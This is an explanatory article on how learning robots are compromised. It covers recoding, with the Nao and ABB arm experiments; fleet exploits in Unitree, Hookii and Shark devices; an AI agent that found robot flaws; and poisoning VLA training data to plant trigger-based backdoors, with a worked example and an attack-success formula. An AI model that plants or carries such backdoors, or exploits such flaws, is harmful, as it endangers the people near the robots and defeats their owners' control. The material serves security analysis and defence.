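# Hacked robots and hacked learning systems: how a compromised learning machine differs from a compromised ordinary device

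## What determines a robot's behaviour, and what counts as compromising it

A robot is a machine that measures its surroundings, computes a response and moves something. For most of the history of robotics, programmers wrote the rules for which movement should follow which measurement. Most working robots still follow that pattern. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, described most robots as pre-programmed or remotely operated for narrow, repetitive sequences. Since about 2022, though, researchers and companies have been building robots around trained models, which are large sets of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the model's outputs resemble recorded examples of the work.

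An ordinary device or a learning robot is compromised when someone who has no right to control it gains control of it. With an ordinary device, the attacker usually changes the software. An attacker has more ways to compromise a learning robot, because its behaviour also depends on its training data and on how its model responds to what its camera and microphone pick up.

### One order, from microphone to motor

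A hypothetical robot arm is bolted to a kitchen counter. It takes spoken orders, and its maker sends it updates over the internet and retrains it on recordings of its own work. Each of these features exists in some product or laboratory. The arm's owner tells it, "Put the red mug in the dishwasher."

The microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers, and the camera does the same with light. Both contain firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. The camera's firmware sets the exposure and packs the pixels into images. Programmers at the manufacturer wrote it, and the owner of the arm will probably never look at it.

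Sound and images then go to a learned planning model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a commercial one from Google. It takes in streamed audio and video, breaks a task into steps, and passes each step to another model or to the robot's programmed functions. For the mug, the steps might be to open the door, grasp the mug, set it on the rack and close the door. The planning model also estimates from the video how much of the task is done. In Google's tests, it put a video frame in the correct fifth of the task 57.4% of the time. This gives some idea of how a learned part differs from a programmed one, since a learned part's answers are right a certain percentage of the time.

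Each step goes to a second learned part, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The first VLA dates from 2023, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's newest in November 2026. A VLA is one kind of policy, the robotics word for the function from what a robot observes to what it does. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write that function as

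$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, $q_t$ is the arm's own reading of its joints, and $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ movements. For the arm used in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), each movement is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far the gripper should close. The simplest designs output only the movements, with no explanation of them.

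In the kitchen arm, programmers wrote all the software that handles the model's output. The seven numbers describe the gripper, so planning software has to convert them into a target angle for each joint, and it rejects targets that lie beyond the arm's reach or inside the counter. It also has to send commands faster than the model produces outputs. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, produces about six outputs a second on a high-end graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa, while robots take commands tens to hundreds of times a second. The arm's model therefore predicts movements in chunks, and the software carries out one chunk while the model computes the next.

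The motor controller comes last. Many times a second, it compares a joint's measured angle with the target angle and adjusts the motor's current to reduce the difference. A few settings determine how strongly it corrects. *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* (Quarta et al., 2017) found these settings in the configuration files of the industrial arms it examined, along with several of the safety limits. A setting can matter as much as a line of code, because the wrong values make the joint overshoot its target even if nobody has changed the program. Many robots also have a simple, separate safety controller that can limit or stop the robot whatever its main software commands. This separation is a matter of degree, since Quarta and colleagues found that manufacturers were moving more of the safety functions into software.

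In other robots, the division between written and learned behaviour falls elsewhere. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) shows a general-purpose model moving an arm without a VLA, by issuing commands such as "grasp" and "place" that programmers had prepared. The robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) combines a learned policy with scripted actions and then trains on its own runs. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) treats the main divide in robot learning as one between skills held inside a trained model and skills that a model writes out as programs. A person can still read such a program, even though a model wrote it.

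All these parts have to exchange data, and many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, to do it. Despite its name, ROS 2 is middleware, a layer of software that carries messages between programs. Each program publishes messages on named channels and subscribes to the ones it needs. The camera program publishes images, the program that runs the VLA subscribes to them and publishes movements, and the motor control program subscribes to the movements. ROS 2 runs on top of an ordinary operating system, often Linux. Anyone with root access, which is full control of that operating system, can replace any program on the arm, edit any configuration file and overwrite the trained model. On a consumer product, the owner may well lack root access while the maker's update service has it.

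Where the model runs varies too. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every system whose hardware was reported ran on a desktop or data-centre graphics card or on a cloud service, and the robot's own computer did at most a small part of the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), by contrast, documents a VLA for local devices. Suppose the kitchen arm's model runs locally. If it ran on a remote server, anyone checking whether the arm was compromised would have to check the server too.

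### Weights and training

The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs. OpenVLA has seven billion of them, and they take up about 15 gigabytes. The code that runs the model is short by comparison and mostly multiplies and adds. With different weights, the same code can make a robot do a different task, such as folding towels.

Nobody types the weights in. The developers of a VLA start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, and continue its training on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task, usually by steering the robot remotely. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) gives the goal of one such training run: to minimise the L2 loss, a measure built from squared differences, between the predicted chunk of movements and the recorded one. In symbols,

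$$\min_\theta \; \lVert \hat{a}_\theta - a^* \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\hat{a}_\theta$ for the model's prediction and $a^*$ for what the demonstrator did. Take a chunk of eight movements, or 56 numbers. The demonstrator closed the gripper at the fifth movement, and the model's output closes it at the seventh. Two of the 56 numbers are then off by one each, which adds 2 to the loss. The training program calculates which way to nudge each weight to make that error smaller, nudges them all slightly, and moves on to the next recording. The formula has no term for mugs, breakages or people. Those come in only through the recordings.

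Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, sometimes a very small one. Kadam and Parsa list several systems that learned a new task from about 50 demonstrations, and Parada reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. OpenVLA's original training used 970,000 recorded episodes. In a common lighter version, which *From Pixels to Tokens* uses, developers keep the original weights fixed and train only a small added set plus the part that outputs movements. A developer, and potentially an attacker, can therefore redirect a model with far less data than it took to build.

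The kitchen arm's maker does this repeatedly. It collects recordings from every arm in the fleet, meaning all the robots that share one maker's software, cloud service or model, then trains on them and sends new weights back to the arms. Versions of this loop already run on real robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled recordings of their work to update one shared policy, and success at a multi-stage phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes the same cycle as continual, with the improved policy returning to the robots and collecting broader experience for the next round. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a deployed policy determines which situations later appear in its own training data. For example, an arm that always reaches for mugs from the left will record few approaches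 from the right. Ordinary software lacks this feedback. Drift is a change in a learned system's behaviour that comes from training on new data, without anyone writing the change.

The arm therefore uses the same internet connection to receive both new code, which somebody wrote and could explain, and files of new weights, which a training program calculated.

### What counts as compromise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *compromise* lists several official definitions. Nearly all of them refer to the "unauthorized" disclosure, modification or use of data and, in one case, modification of a device. For a machine that moves, a definition based on behaviour is more useful. Such a machine is compromised when someone without authority has changed, or can steer, what it does.

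This definition excludes the mere leaking of information, which NIST includes. A stranger who copies the arm's kitchen videos has wronged the household, but the arm still puts the mugs where it did before. The words "can steer" broaden the definition, though, so the arm is already compromised once an intruder gains root access, even if they have done nothing with it yet.

Whether a robot causes harm does not determine whether it is compromised. The arm may drop a mug on someone's foot because of a worn gearbox, a programming mistake, a greasy camera lens or a model that was not trained on mugs of that shape. These are malfunctions, because nobody has taken control of the arm. An intruder who quietly improves the arm's grip, however, has compromised it.

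Misuse by the rightful owner is not compromise either. If the owner orders the arm to throw plates at a neighbour's cat, the fault lies with a person who was entitled to give orders. But being entitled to give some orders doesn't entitle a person to change the robot in any way they like. A dinner guest may ask for a glass of water but may not install software. The owner may give any order, though the terms of sale may reserve firmware changes for the maker, and people disagree about whether an owner who changes the firmware anyway is an intruder. The definition cannot settle that disagreement, but it makes clear that the disagreement is about authority.

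A design that the maker intended is not a compromise, even if other people dislike it. Suppose the arm uploads video of the kitchen for retraining, and the owner finds out a year later. The owner may have good grounds for complaint, even legal ones, but the machine is doing what the people responsible for its design decided it should do. The same is true of a remote-access channel that the maker built in for repairs. The channel becomes part of a compromise, without itself changing, when an outsider uses it or an employee uses it without the company's approval.

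### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can act on the arm's code and settings, on its learned weights, or on its live input.

A robot's code and settings include its firmware, operating system, ROS 2 programs, planning software and configuration files. Recoding means changing these directly to alter the machine's behaviour. The change lasts until somebody removes it.

An attacker who never touches the arm may still be able to change the weights indirectly, by planting training data that teaches the robot the behaviour the attacker wants. This is called poisoning. The maker's training program then makes the change, and the maker's update service delivers it to the fleet. Li and colleagues divide the life of a VLA by time, into data collection, training and live use. If the stages are grouped instead by the part of the robot they affect, the first two belong together, because whatever happens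 in either one ends up in the weights.

Live input is whatever reaches the camera and microphone while the arm is working. Someone who arranges a misleading scene, or calls out an order through an open window, can steer the arm without changing its code or weights, and the compromise lasts only as long as the input does. Ordinary devices can also be misled by their input, as when a lamp beside a thermostat makes it register a warm room. A thermostat takes in only one number, though, so an engineer can work out its response to every possible value, whereas nobody can work out the arm's response to every image a kitchen camera might produce.

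### What there is to compare behaviour with

The dishwasher next to the arm is an ordinary device whose program contains an instruction to stop the pump when the door opens. If the pump runs with the door open, a technician can compare the program in the machine with the maker's copy, byte by byte, and can also read the instruction and check whether the machine is following it. Programs contain mistakes, and manufacturers never write down everything they intend, but what the pump should do is written down somewhere.

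A byte-by-byte comparison still works for the arm's weights, because they are stored in a file, and a single differing number means that the file is not the one the maker sent out. Retraining complicates this only because the maker's own copy keeps changing. But a person cannot audit the weights as the technician audits the dishwasher, by finding the instruction responsible for a behaviour and checking it against what the designer meant. The weights are seven billion numbers, with no line that tells the arm to put mugs on the rack upside down. Jena and colleagues write that a VLA's competence "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training". Taken literally, that is too strong, since fine-tuning is a way of editing a model, but it is true of this kind of audit.

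The data and the training goal take the place of the text. Suppose the arm sets a mug upright on the rack, and it fills with dirty water. If every demonstrator turned mugs over, the recordings give good reason to call that an error. But if the object is a lidded travel flask, and no recording contains one, neither the data nor the training goal settles which way up it should go. The answer depends on what the owner and the maker would want, which nobody wrote down.

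Makers fill part of the gap with trials. *Learning from Fleet Experience* ran each task 120 times, on robots that had supplied none of the training data. A success rate of 98.3% in these trials means two failures in 120, and nobody can tell from the rate alone whether those failures were ordinary errors or behaviour that somebody had planted. The rate also applies only to the conditions tested. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

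The training goal is an even weaker standard if an attacker has planted recordings in the training data. The model is then trained to match those recordings too, so weights that reproduce the planted movements score well.

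## Changing behaviour by rewriting software or settings

A person who recodes a robot may need to change only a single character to produce a new behaviour, while a training program may adjust billions of weights. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how small a code change can be enough, using a robot they had built to be helpful.

### One line in a helpful robot

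The experiment used two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One Nao stood in for a person, and the other was that person's assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons. In each trial, one button was correct and the other carried a penalty. The experimenters gave the assistant's program the correct button, then sent the "human" walking towards one of them.

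About once a second, the assistant's program ran a three-step loop. First it listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point at the left button, or point at the right one.

Next, the program predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It compared the human's direction of travel with the direction of each button and took the closer match as the human's goal. It then extended both robots' paths. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop at that point because of their obstacle avoidance. The program also contained a fixed assumption that the human would go to whichever button the assistant pointed at.

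The last step was to evaluate the predictions. For each one, the program computed a score for the human and a score for the assistant itself, both with the same formula:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (d_j - t)}}, \qquad \beta = 10, \quad t = 0.25$$

Here $d_j$ is the predicted final distance between robot $j$ and the *incorrect* button. A robot that ends up on the incorrect button ($d_j = 0$) scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre or more away scores almost exactly 1. The program then combined the two scores into a single value $q$ for each action and carried out the action with the highest value, provided the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

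The robot's ethical behaviour depended entirely on the line of code that combined the scores. In the first version, this line was $q = q_{\text{human}}$, so only the human's outcome counted. If the human is walking towards the wrong button and the robot does nothing, the predicted score is about 0.08. If the robot points at the correct button, the program predicts that the human will turn round, and the score is about 1. The robot therefore waves its arms and points.

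Vanderelst and Winfield then changed that line twice, and left the rest of the program alone.

| Scoring rule | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|
| $q = q_{\text{human}}$ (helpful) | Points at the correct button | Does nothing |
| $q = q_{\text{robot}}$ (competitive) | Walks to the correct button itself | Walks to the correct button itself |
| $q = -q_{\text{human}}$ (aggressive) | Does nothing | Points at the wrong button |

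The aggressive version gains nothing by interfering. It never goes to the correct button itself, and it interferes only when the human is about to win. It needs the same abilities as the helpful version, since a program has to predict what will help somebody before it can reliably do the opposite. The paper's main argument is that the machinery an ethical robot requires will work equally well for an unethical one.

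The paper describes the change as a line of code in one place and as a parameter in another, and recoding covers both. The experiment involved recoding but no compromise, because Vanderelst and Winfield were entitled to reprogram their own robot, although it would have pointed at the same buttons if a stranger had added the minus sign.

### Whether explicit rules are a single weak point

Explicit ethical rules might even give a robot a single point of vulnerability. If everything that makes the robot helpful sits in one line of code, an attacker has only that line to find. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where each contributor answers separately, Winfield defends machines with explicit ethics as a scientific project but "remains skeptical of the wisdom" of using them in the real world.

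The Nao program has more than one point where an attacker could change the assistant's behaviour. The program receives the correct answer at the start of each trial, so an attacker could leave the rule at $q = q_{\text{human}}$ and swap the two answers instead. When the human walks towards the correct button, the program would then compute a low score for doing nothing and a high one for pointing at the other button, so the assistant would point at the wrong one. When the human walks towards the wrong button, the assistant would do nothing. This is the behaviour in the bottom row of the table, produced without changing the ethical rule. An attacker could also cause harm by altering the prediction step, for example by reversing the assumption about what happens when the assistant points.

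Removing the explicit rule would not help much either, because an intruder who can edit that line can usually edit the other lines too. If the robot's good behaviour were spread through the weights of a trained model, the intruder would have no single line to change, but could still replace the whole weights file.

The explicit rule makes the attack easier. The attacker needs no training data or graphics cards, and can tell in advance what the minus sign will do. The rule also helps a defender somewhat, because a rule in one known place is easy to read and check. Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted that this would stop a determined hacker.

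### Altered settings in an industrial arm

The Nao experiment took place in a small arena, with a rule the researchers had written themselves. A year later, *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* tested what an outsider could do to a commercial machine, an ABB arm with six joints that could carry 6 kg. It had cost about $75,000, including its cage, controller and installation. The findings describe the software as it was in 2017.

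The study began with three things that any industrial robot should do. The first is accuracy: the robot should read its sensors precisely and keep its movements within acceptable error. Safety means that operators get correct information and can trigger emergency procedures that work quickly. By integrity the study meant that the controller should keep bad control logic from damaging the robot's own parts. (In computer security, the word more often means that nobody has altered a file.)

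Quarta and colleagues then sorted attacks into five classes by what the attacker alters:

- the settings of the control loop, which include speed limits and the properties of the brakes;
- the calibration data, with which the controller corrects known errors in its measurements of the joints;
- the production program, which contains the task itself;
- the robot's actual state, such as whether it is in manual or automatic mode;
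- the state that the operator sees on the screen.

According to the study, any of the first four attacks can violate all three requirements. Falsifying the screen threatens only safety, because the arm still moves as programmed.

The team got full control of the arm's main computer over a network and tried out three attacks. The one against accuracy is the most instructive, because it changed so little. Each joint of the arm had a PID controller, a standard method of correcting errors. In its textbook form, it computes the command to the motor as

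$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where $e(t)$ is the gap between the joint's target angle and its measured angle. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to gaps that have built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Quarta and colleagues halved one of the three $K$ values in the arm's settings file, the $K_p$ of the first joint. A joint that was one degree behind its target now got half the immediate push that it would have got before.

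The researchers then had the arm move in a straight line. Its path shifted by less than 2 mm, which most people watching would miss. According to the study, that can be enough to ruin the workpiece, depending on the job. A bad weld in a car body could later endanger whoever drives the car.

The false value was in the settings file, and the code that moved the arm was unchanged. The code read a number from the file, multiplied the error by it and sent out the result, as its programmers had intended. An engineer who checked the code line by line would have found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the right value would have exposed the false one.

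In the attack on safety, the team altered the software of the handheld unit an operator uses to control the arm. The screen then showed that the motors were off and the arm was in manual mode, when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. The danger came from misleading the operator, who might reasonably have trusted the screen and walked into the cage.

The team did not test the attack on integrity on the arm. The attack was meant to drive the joints past their physical limits so that the robot would collapse on itself, and the team did not want to destroy the equipment. Instead, they prepared the altered settings and showed them to a technician who normally ran the robot. The technician confirmed that the settings would be destructive. This judgement is good evidence, but it is weaker than the 2 mm result, which the team measured.

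ABB fixed most of the flaws. Some were hard to remove without breaking the way the controller starts up. The company regarded another weakness, the way the controller stored users' passwords, as a design choice, because it saw the login system mainly as a way to keep workers from making mistakes. Many users in 2017 also seem to have seen little risk of a deliberate attack. More than half of the 20 specialists who answered the team's survey did not consider a cyber attack on a robot realistic.

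### From one robot to a fleet

Quarta and colleagues attacked one robot arm in a laboratory. They also searched public indexes of internet-connected devices and found 28 industrial robots whose file servers were open to the internet. An attacker would have had to attack them one at a time.

Consumer and humanoid robots have changed this, because the robots in a fleet have much in common. They run the same firmware, so a flaw found in one exists in all of them. Some use the same secret keys. Most report to the same cloud service, which can send commands to all of them. Robots with radios can also, at least in principle, attack each other.

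The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has had trouble with nearly all of these. On 20 September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a set of flaws, which they named UniPwn, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to give a new robot their Wi-Fi name and password. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaws affected two models of four-legged robot and two humanoids. The robots encrypted the connection, but Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that every unit used the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could communicate with all the others. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) adds that the robots checked who was connecting only by matching one fixed word.

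The last flaw let an attacker run commands on the robot with root access. The robot's software inserted the Wi-Fi details into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could enter instructions in their place. Many models had the same flaw because all of Unitree's firmware descends from one body of code, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

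Makris and Finisterre said that the attack was "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without human direction. They had been trying to reach Unitree since the spring. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* says the flaws were still unpatched on the day the two researchers went public.

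Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre also call the security design of Unitree's G1 humanoid the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their table comparing it with the industry lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, although the same paper describes two keys that are identical on every unit. The most charitable explanation may be that the industry average was very low.

Eleven months later, on 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a new way to get root access to the G1 EDU, a separate model in the same line as the G1. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the robot accepted a first Bluetooth message from anyone, but the later steps of the Wi-Fi set-up required a key specific to that robot, rather than a single shared key. However, Unitree's cloud service would send a robot's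 key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi software and take control of the computer that makes the robot walk by sending a message too long for the memory set aside for it.

Laflamme also said the attack could spread from robot to robot, and tested this on two G1s in one room. The test shows that one robot can infect another, but not whether an infection would spread through a warehouse, where robots move out of range, run different firmware versions and spend hours switched off. In the original method, each newly infected robot also needed the cloud service to supply the next robot's key.

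That is also why Unitree could interrupt the attack so quickly. The company added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. According to The Hacker News, this stopped the attack as demonstrated, but someone who already had the robot's key or an account tied to that robot could still attack it. The flaws in the robot itself needed new firmware. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this.

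A cloud service can spread both a flaw and its fix across a fleet of devices. For example, vacuum cleaners from the US brand Shark each identified themselves to the cloud with a digital certificate, but the certificates' permissions were much too broad. A researcher known as tokay0, who owned two of the vacuums, used the certificate from one to control the other. This control included the camera on models that had one. In 24 hours of watching one region of the cloud service, tokay0 saw about 674,000 serial numbers that gave the sort of reply associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that this figure counts machines seen on the network, not machines hacked. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, fixed the flaw on its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install.

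TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) covers a smaller company's fleet. It reports on an investigation by The Verge, which found that one researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all of the company's active robots. The remote takeover described in TechSpot's headline would be a compromise, whereas reading conversations is only a leak.

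### An AI agent and three consumer robots

Finding such flaws used to take people who understood both robots and computer security. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that the need for this expertise no longer does much to protect robots. They gave an AI agent called CAI the product names of three consumer robots, with no technical documents, and asked it to look for weaknesses. It found 38: nine in a Hookii robot lawnmower, twelve in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk, and seventeen in a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The team rated 30 of them as critical or high severity.

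Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes CAI. The company also sells a defensive product for robots, and the paper ends by calling for AI-based successors to such products. The flaws are no less real for this, but these interests are a reason to read the claims about speed and autonomy closely. The conclusion refers to CAI's ability to find and exploit flaws "autonomously", but the methods section describes a human operator who guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud servers.

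The paper puts CAI's total time at about seven hours, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The authors say these times are approximate and don't come from controlled measurements. The exoskeleton allowed a real comparison, because an outside team of people tested it separately and got similar results in about five hours. The safest conclusion is that an AI agent with some human guidance can now do this work in an afternoon, and that its advantage over good specialists is uncertain.

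A series of weaknesses, starting in a single lawnmower, gave testers control of a fleet. A maintenance service on the mower gave root access without a password to anyone on the same network. The mower's files contained login details that were identical on every Hookii mower. Those details gave access to the company's message server, where the administrator's account still had its factory password. From there, the testers could list 267 connected mowers, and they confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

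The researchers had root access to the mower on their bench, so they could have rewritten its software. They could send commands to the 267 mowers but not recode them, and the mowers' own unaltered software would have carried out those commands. Both kinds of access count as compromises.

The window-cleaning robot accepted Bluetooth commands from any nearby device, and the testers got sixteen commands to work, including motor control. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window. The robot also accepted new firmware without checking who had produced it. The testers established this using only harmless data, without rewriting the robot's software.

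The exoskeleton has a possible flaw that resembles the case of the aggressive Nao. While reading its software, the team found a number conversion that might reverse a motor's setting for certain values, making the machine push a leg the wrong way. They had no working demonstration. The team found two of the exoskeleton's twelve flaws only by reading the code, and one of the window cleaner's seventeen flaws appeared only once.

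Nearly all the serious findings were elementary, such as a missing password or a factory password that nobody had changed. An AI agent can find such flaws without exceptional skill if it is cheap to run and checks every possible way in, even on products that no specialist would have spent a week on. The team tried to contact all three manufacturers, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The team also decided not to apply for CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws, because it considers the system ineffective. Anyone who counts robot flaws by their CVE numbers will therefore miss all 38.

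### How common such flaws are

Any count of robot flaws is incomplete and depends on which robots researchers have tested. In 2017 the consultancy IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in just over a dozen robots, one of its researchers later recalled (IOActive, 2026). *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) described an early attempt to collect such findings in one place.

The newest collection is a separate database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened it on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November. The group assessed 1,134 records and found that attackers could exploit 897 of the flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required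 touching the hardware. These figures include flaws in the AI software, so they don't describe robots alone.

Of the 255 records of robot flaws, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The database has confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. The researchers also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though they stress that this is their own assessment, not a count of actual attacks.

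Some of the flaws outside the 49.8% may also have been fixed, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw without telling anyone. When a company makes the repair on its own servers, as SharkNinja did, the owner has no new firmware version to look up. But unrecorded fixes alone are unlikely to explain a gap of forty percentage points between robots and AI software. Some of the gap is probably due to companies that refuse to read reports and to robots that are costly to take out of service for an update. The security firm VicOne helped to build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject. The records are also a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because they cover flaws that researchers chose to look for and publish, and researchers may well prefer flaws that can be exploited remotely.

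### The marks of recoding

The minus sign in the Nao's program and the halved number in the ABB arm's settings file share some features that an investigator can look for.

Both changes are discrete, meaning that at any given moment the machine either has the altered file or doesn't. The Nao's rule changed from $q_{\text{human}}$ to $-q_{\text{human}}$ with no version in between. The effect may come later than the edit. The ABB arm's handheld unit, for example, began to show false information only after a restart.

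Both changes are also in a specific place, so someone can point to the line of code or the number that changed and often say what it does. Finding that place may still be hard. Quarta and colleagues had to work out how ABB had scrambled its settings files before they could read them, and an engineer has no reason to open the file until someone notices the 2 mm difference.

An attacker who only sends commands may leave no such trace. If somebody had used Hookii's message server to drive 267 lawnmowers into flower beds, the software on every mower could still have matched the manufacturer's copy. The evidence would have been in the server's records, if the company kept any. A manufacturer's ordinary update is also as discrete and easy to locate as an intruder's edit, so finding a change doesn't establish whether the person who wrote it was entitled to. Signed updates help settle this because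 they carry cryptographic proof of who issued them.

Finally, an altered file can be copied exactly, so it gives every identical robot the same altered program. This is why a worm could work among robots with common firmware. The physical results may vary a little, since an arm with worn gears or a heavier tool might stray by 3 mm where a new one strays by 2 mm, but the number in the settings file will be the same in both. Exact copying also helps the manufacturer, because reinstalling a clean copy of the firmware restores the original code or setting.

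## Changing behaviour by poisoning the training data

Suppose the maker of the kitchen arm takes some of its training recordings from outside contributors. One contributor sends in a hundred normal recordings and three in which a blue sponge is beside the sink and the arm drops the mug on the floor. The maker trains the arm's model on the whole collection and tests the new weights in a kitchen that has no blue sponge. The arm puts the mugs in the dishwasher as it should, so the maker sends the weights to the fleet. Arms in the fleet may then drop mugs when there is a blue sponge beside the sink.

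This contributor has poisoned the training data. The maker's training program worked correctly, but the poisoned data gave the machine a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger here is a sponge, but it can also be a word or a situation.

### How ordinary training produces a backdoor

If some of the recordings are planted, the error that the training program minimises has two parts:

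$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{planted}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average error on the genuine recordings, $L_{\text{planted}}$ is the average error on the planted ones, and $\lambda$ determines how much the planted ones count. Attackers who run the training can choose $\lambda$. If they only contribute data, $\lambda$ is fixed at roughly the number of planted recordings divided by the number of genuine ones. With three planted recordings and 320 genuine ones, it is about 0.009.

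That seems too small to matter, and without a trigger it would be. Suppose the planted and genuine recordings show the same scene with the same instruction, but the gripper is closed (1) in the genuine ones and open (0) in the planted ones. The model can give only one answer, $a$, so the training program minimises

$$(a-1)^2 + 0.009\,a^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 1/1.009 \approx 0.991$. The gripper still closes 99% of the way, and the mug stays in it.

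A trigger removes this conflict. Because the blue sponge appears only in the planted recordings, the model can learn to open the gripper when the sponge is present and close it otherwise, so the error on both the genuine and the planted recordings can fall towards zero. Once the model handles the genuine recordings well, much of the remaining error comes from the planted ones, and training can reduce that error only if the model learns the exception too. Li and colleagues describe training on such a mixture as learning the original task and the backdoor task jointly.

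In a real model the two tasks share weights, so they interfere with each other. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes that would improve performance on the genuine recordings with those that would improve it on the planted ones, and found that they conflicted 68% of the time in ordinary mixed training. If there are very few planted recordings, the genuine ones can outweigh their effect.

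The planted movements also have to follow a pattern. *BadVLA* (2025), an early study of backdoors in VLAs, paired a visual mark with random movements for comparison. The resulting model completed no tasks, with or without the mark. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead planted the exact opposite of the right movements. Across five tasks on a real arm, the reversed movements made the robot fail in 89–92% of triggered trials, compared with 68–76% for random movements, and disrupted its normal work less. A model can learn to reverse the right movement, but all it can learn from random movements is their average.

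### Measuring how well a backdoor works

An attacker usually wants the robot to go wrong when the trigger is present and to work normally the rest of the time, because an owner would soon return a robot that always failed. *BadVLA* combines the two aims in one score, the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{S^{\text{attacked}}_{\text{trigger}}}{S^{\text{clean}}_{\text{trigger}}}\right) \times \frac{S^{\text{attacked}}_{\text{no trigger}}}{S^{\text{clean}}_{\text{no trigger}}}\right)$$

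Each $S$ is the share of tasks a model completes. The first factor measures how much of the robot's ability is lost with the trigger present, and the second measures how much remains without it. The cap at 1 is there because an attacked model sometimes does slightly better than a clean one on ordinary tasks.

Suppose a clean model completes 96% of its tasks whether or not the trigger is present. The attacked model completes 94% without the trigger and 3% with it. The score is then

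$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{96}\right) \times \frac{94}{96} \approx 0.969 \times 0.979 \approx 0.949$$

or about 95%. The comparison with a clean model in the presence of the trigger is important, because an unfamiliar object or word can confuse a model that nobody has attacked.

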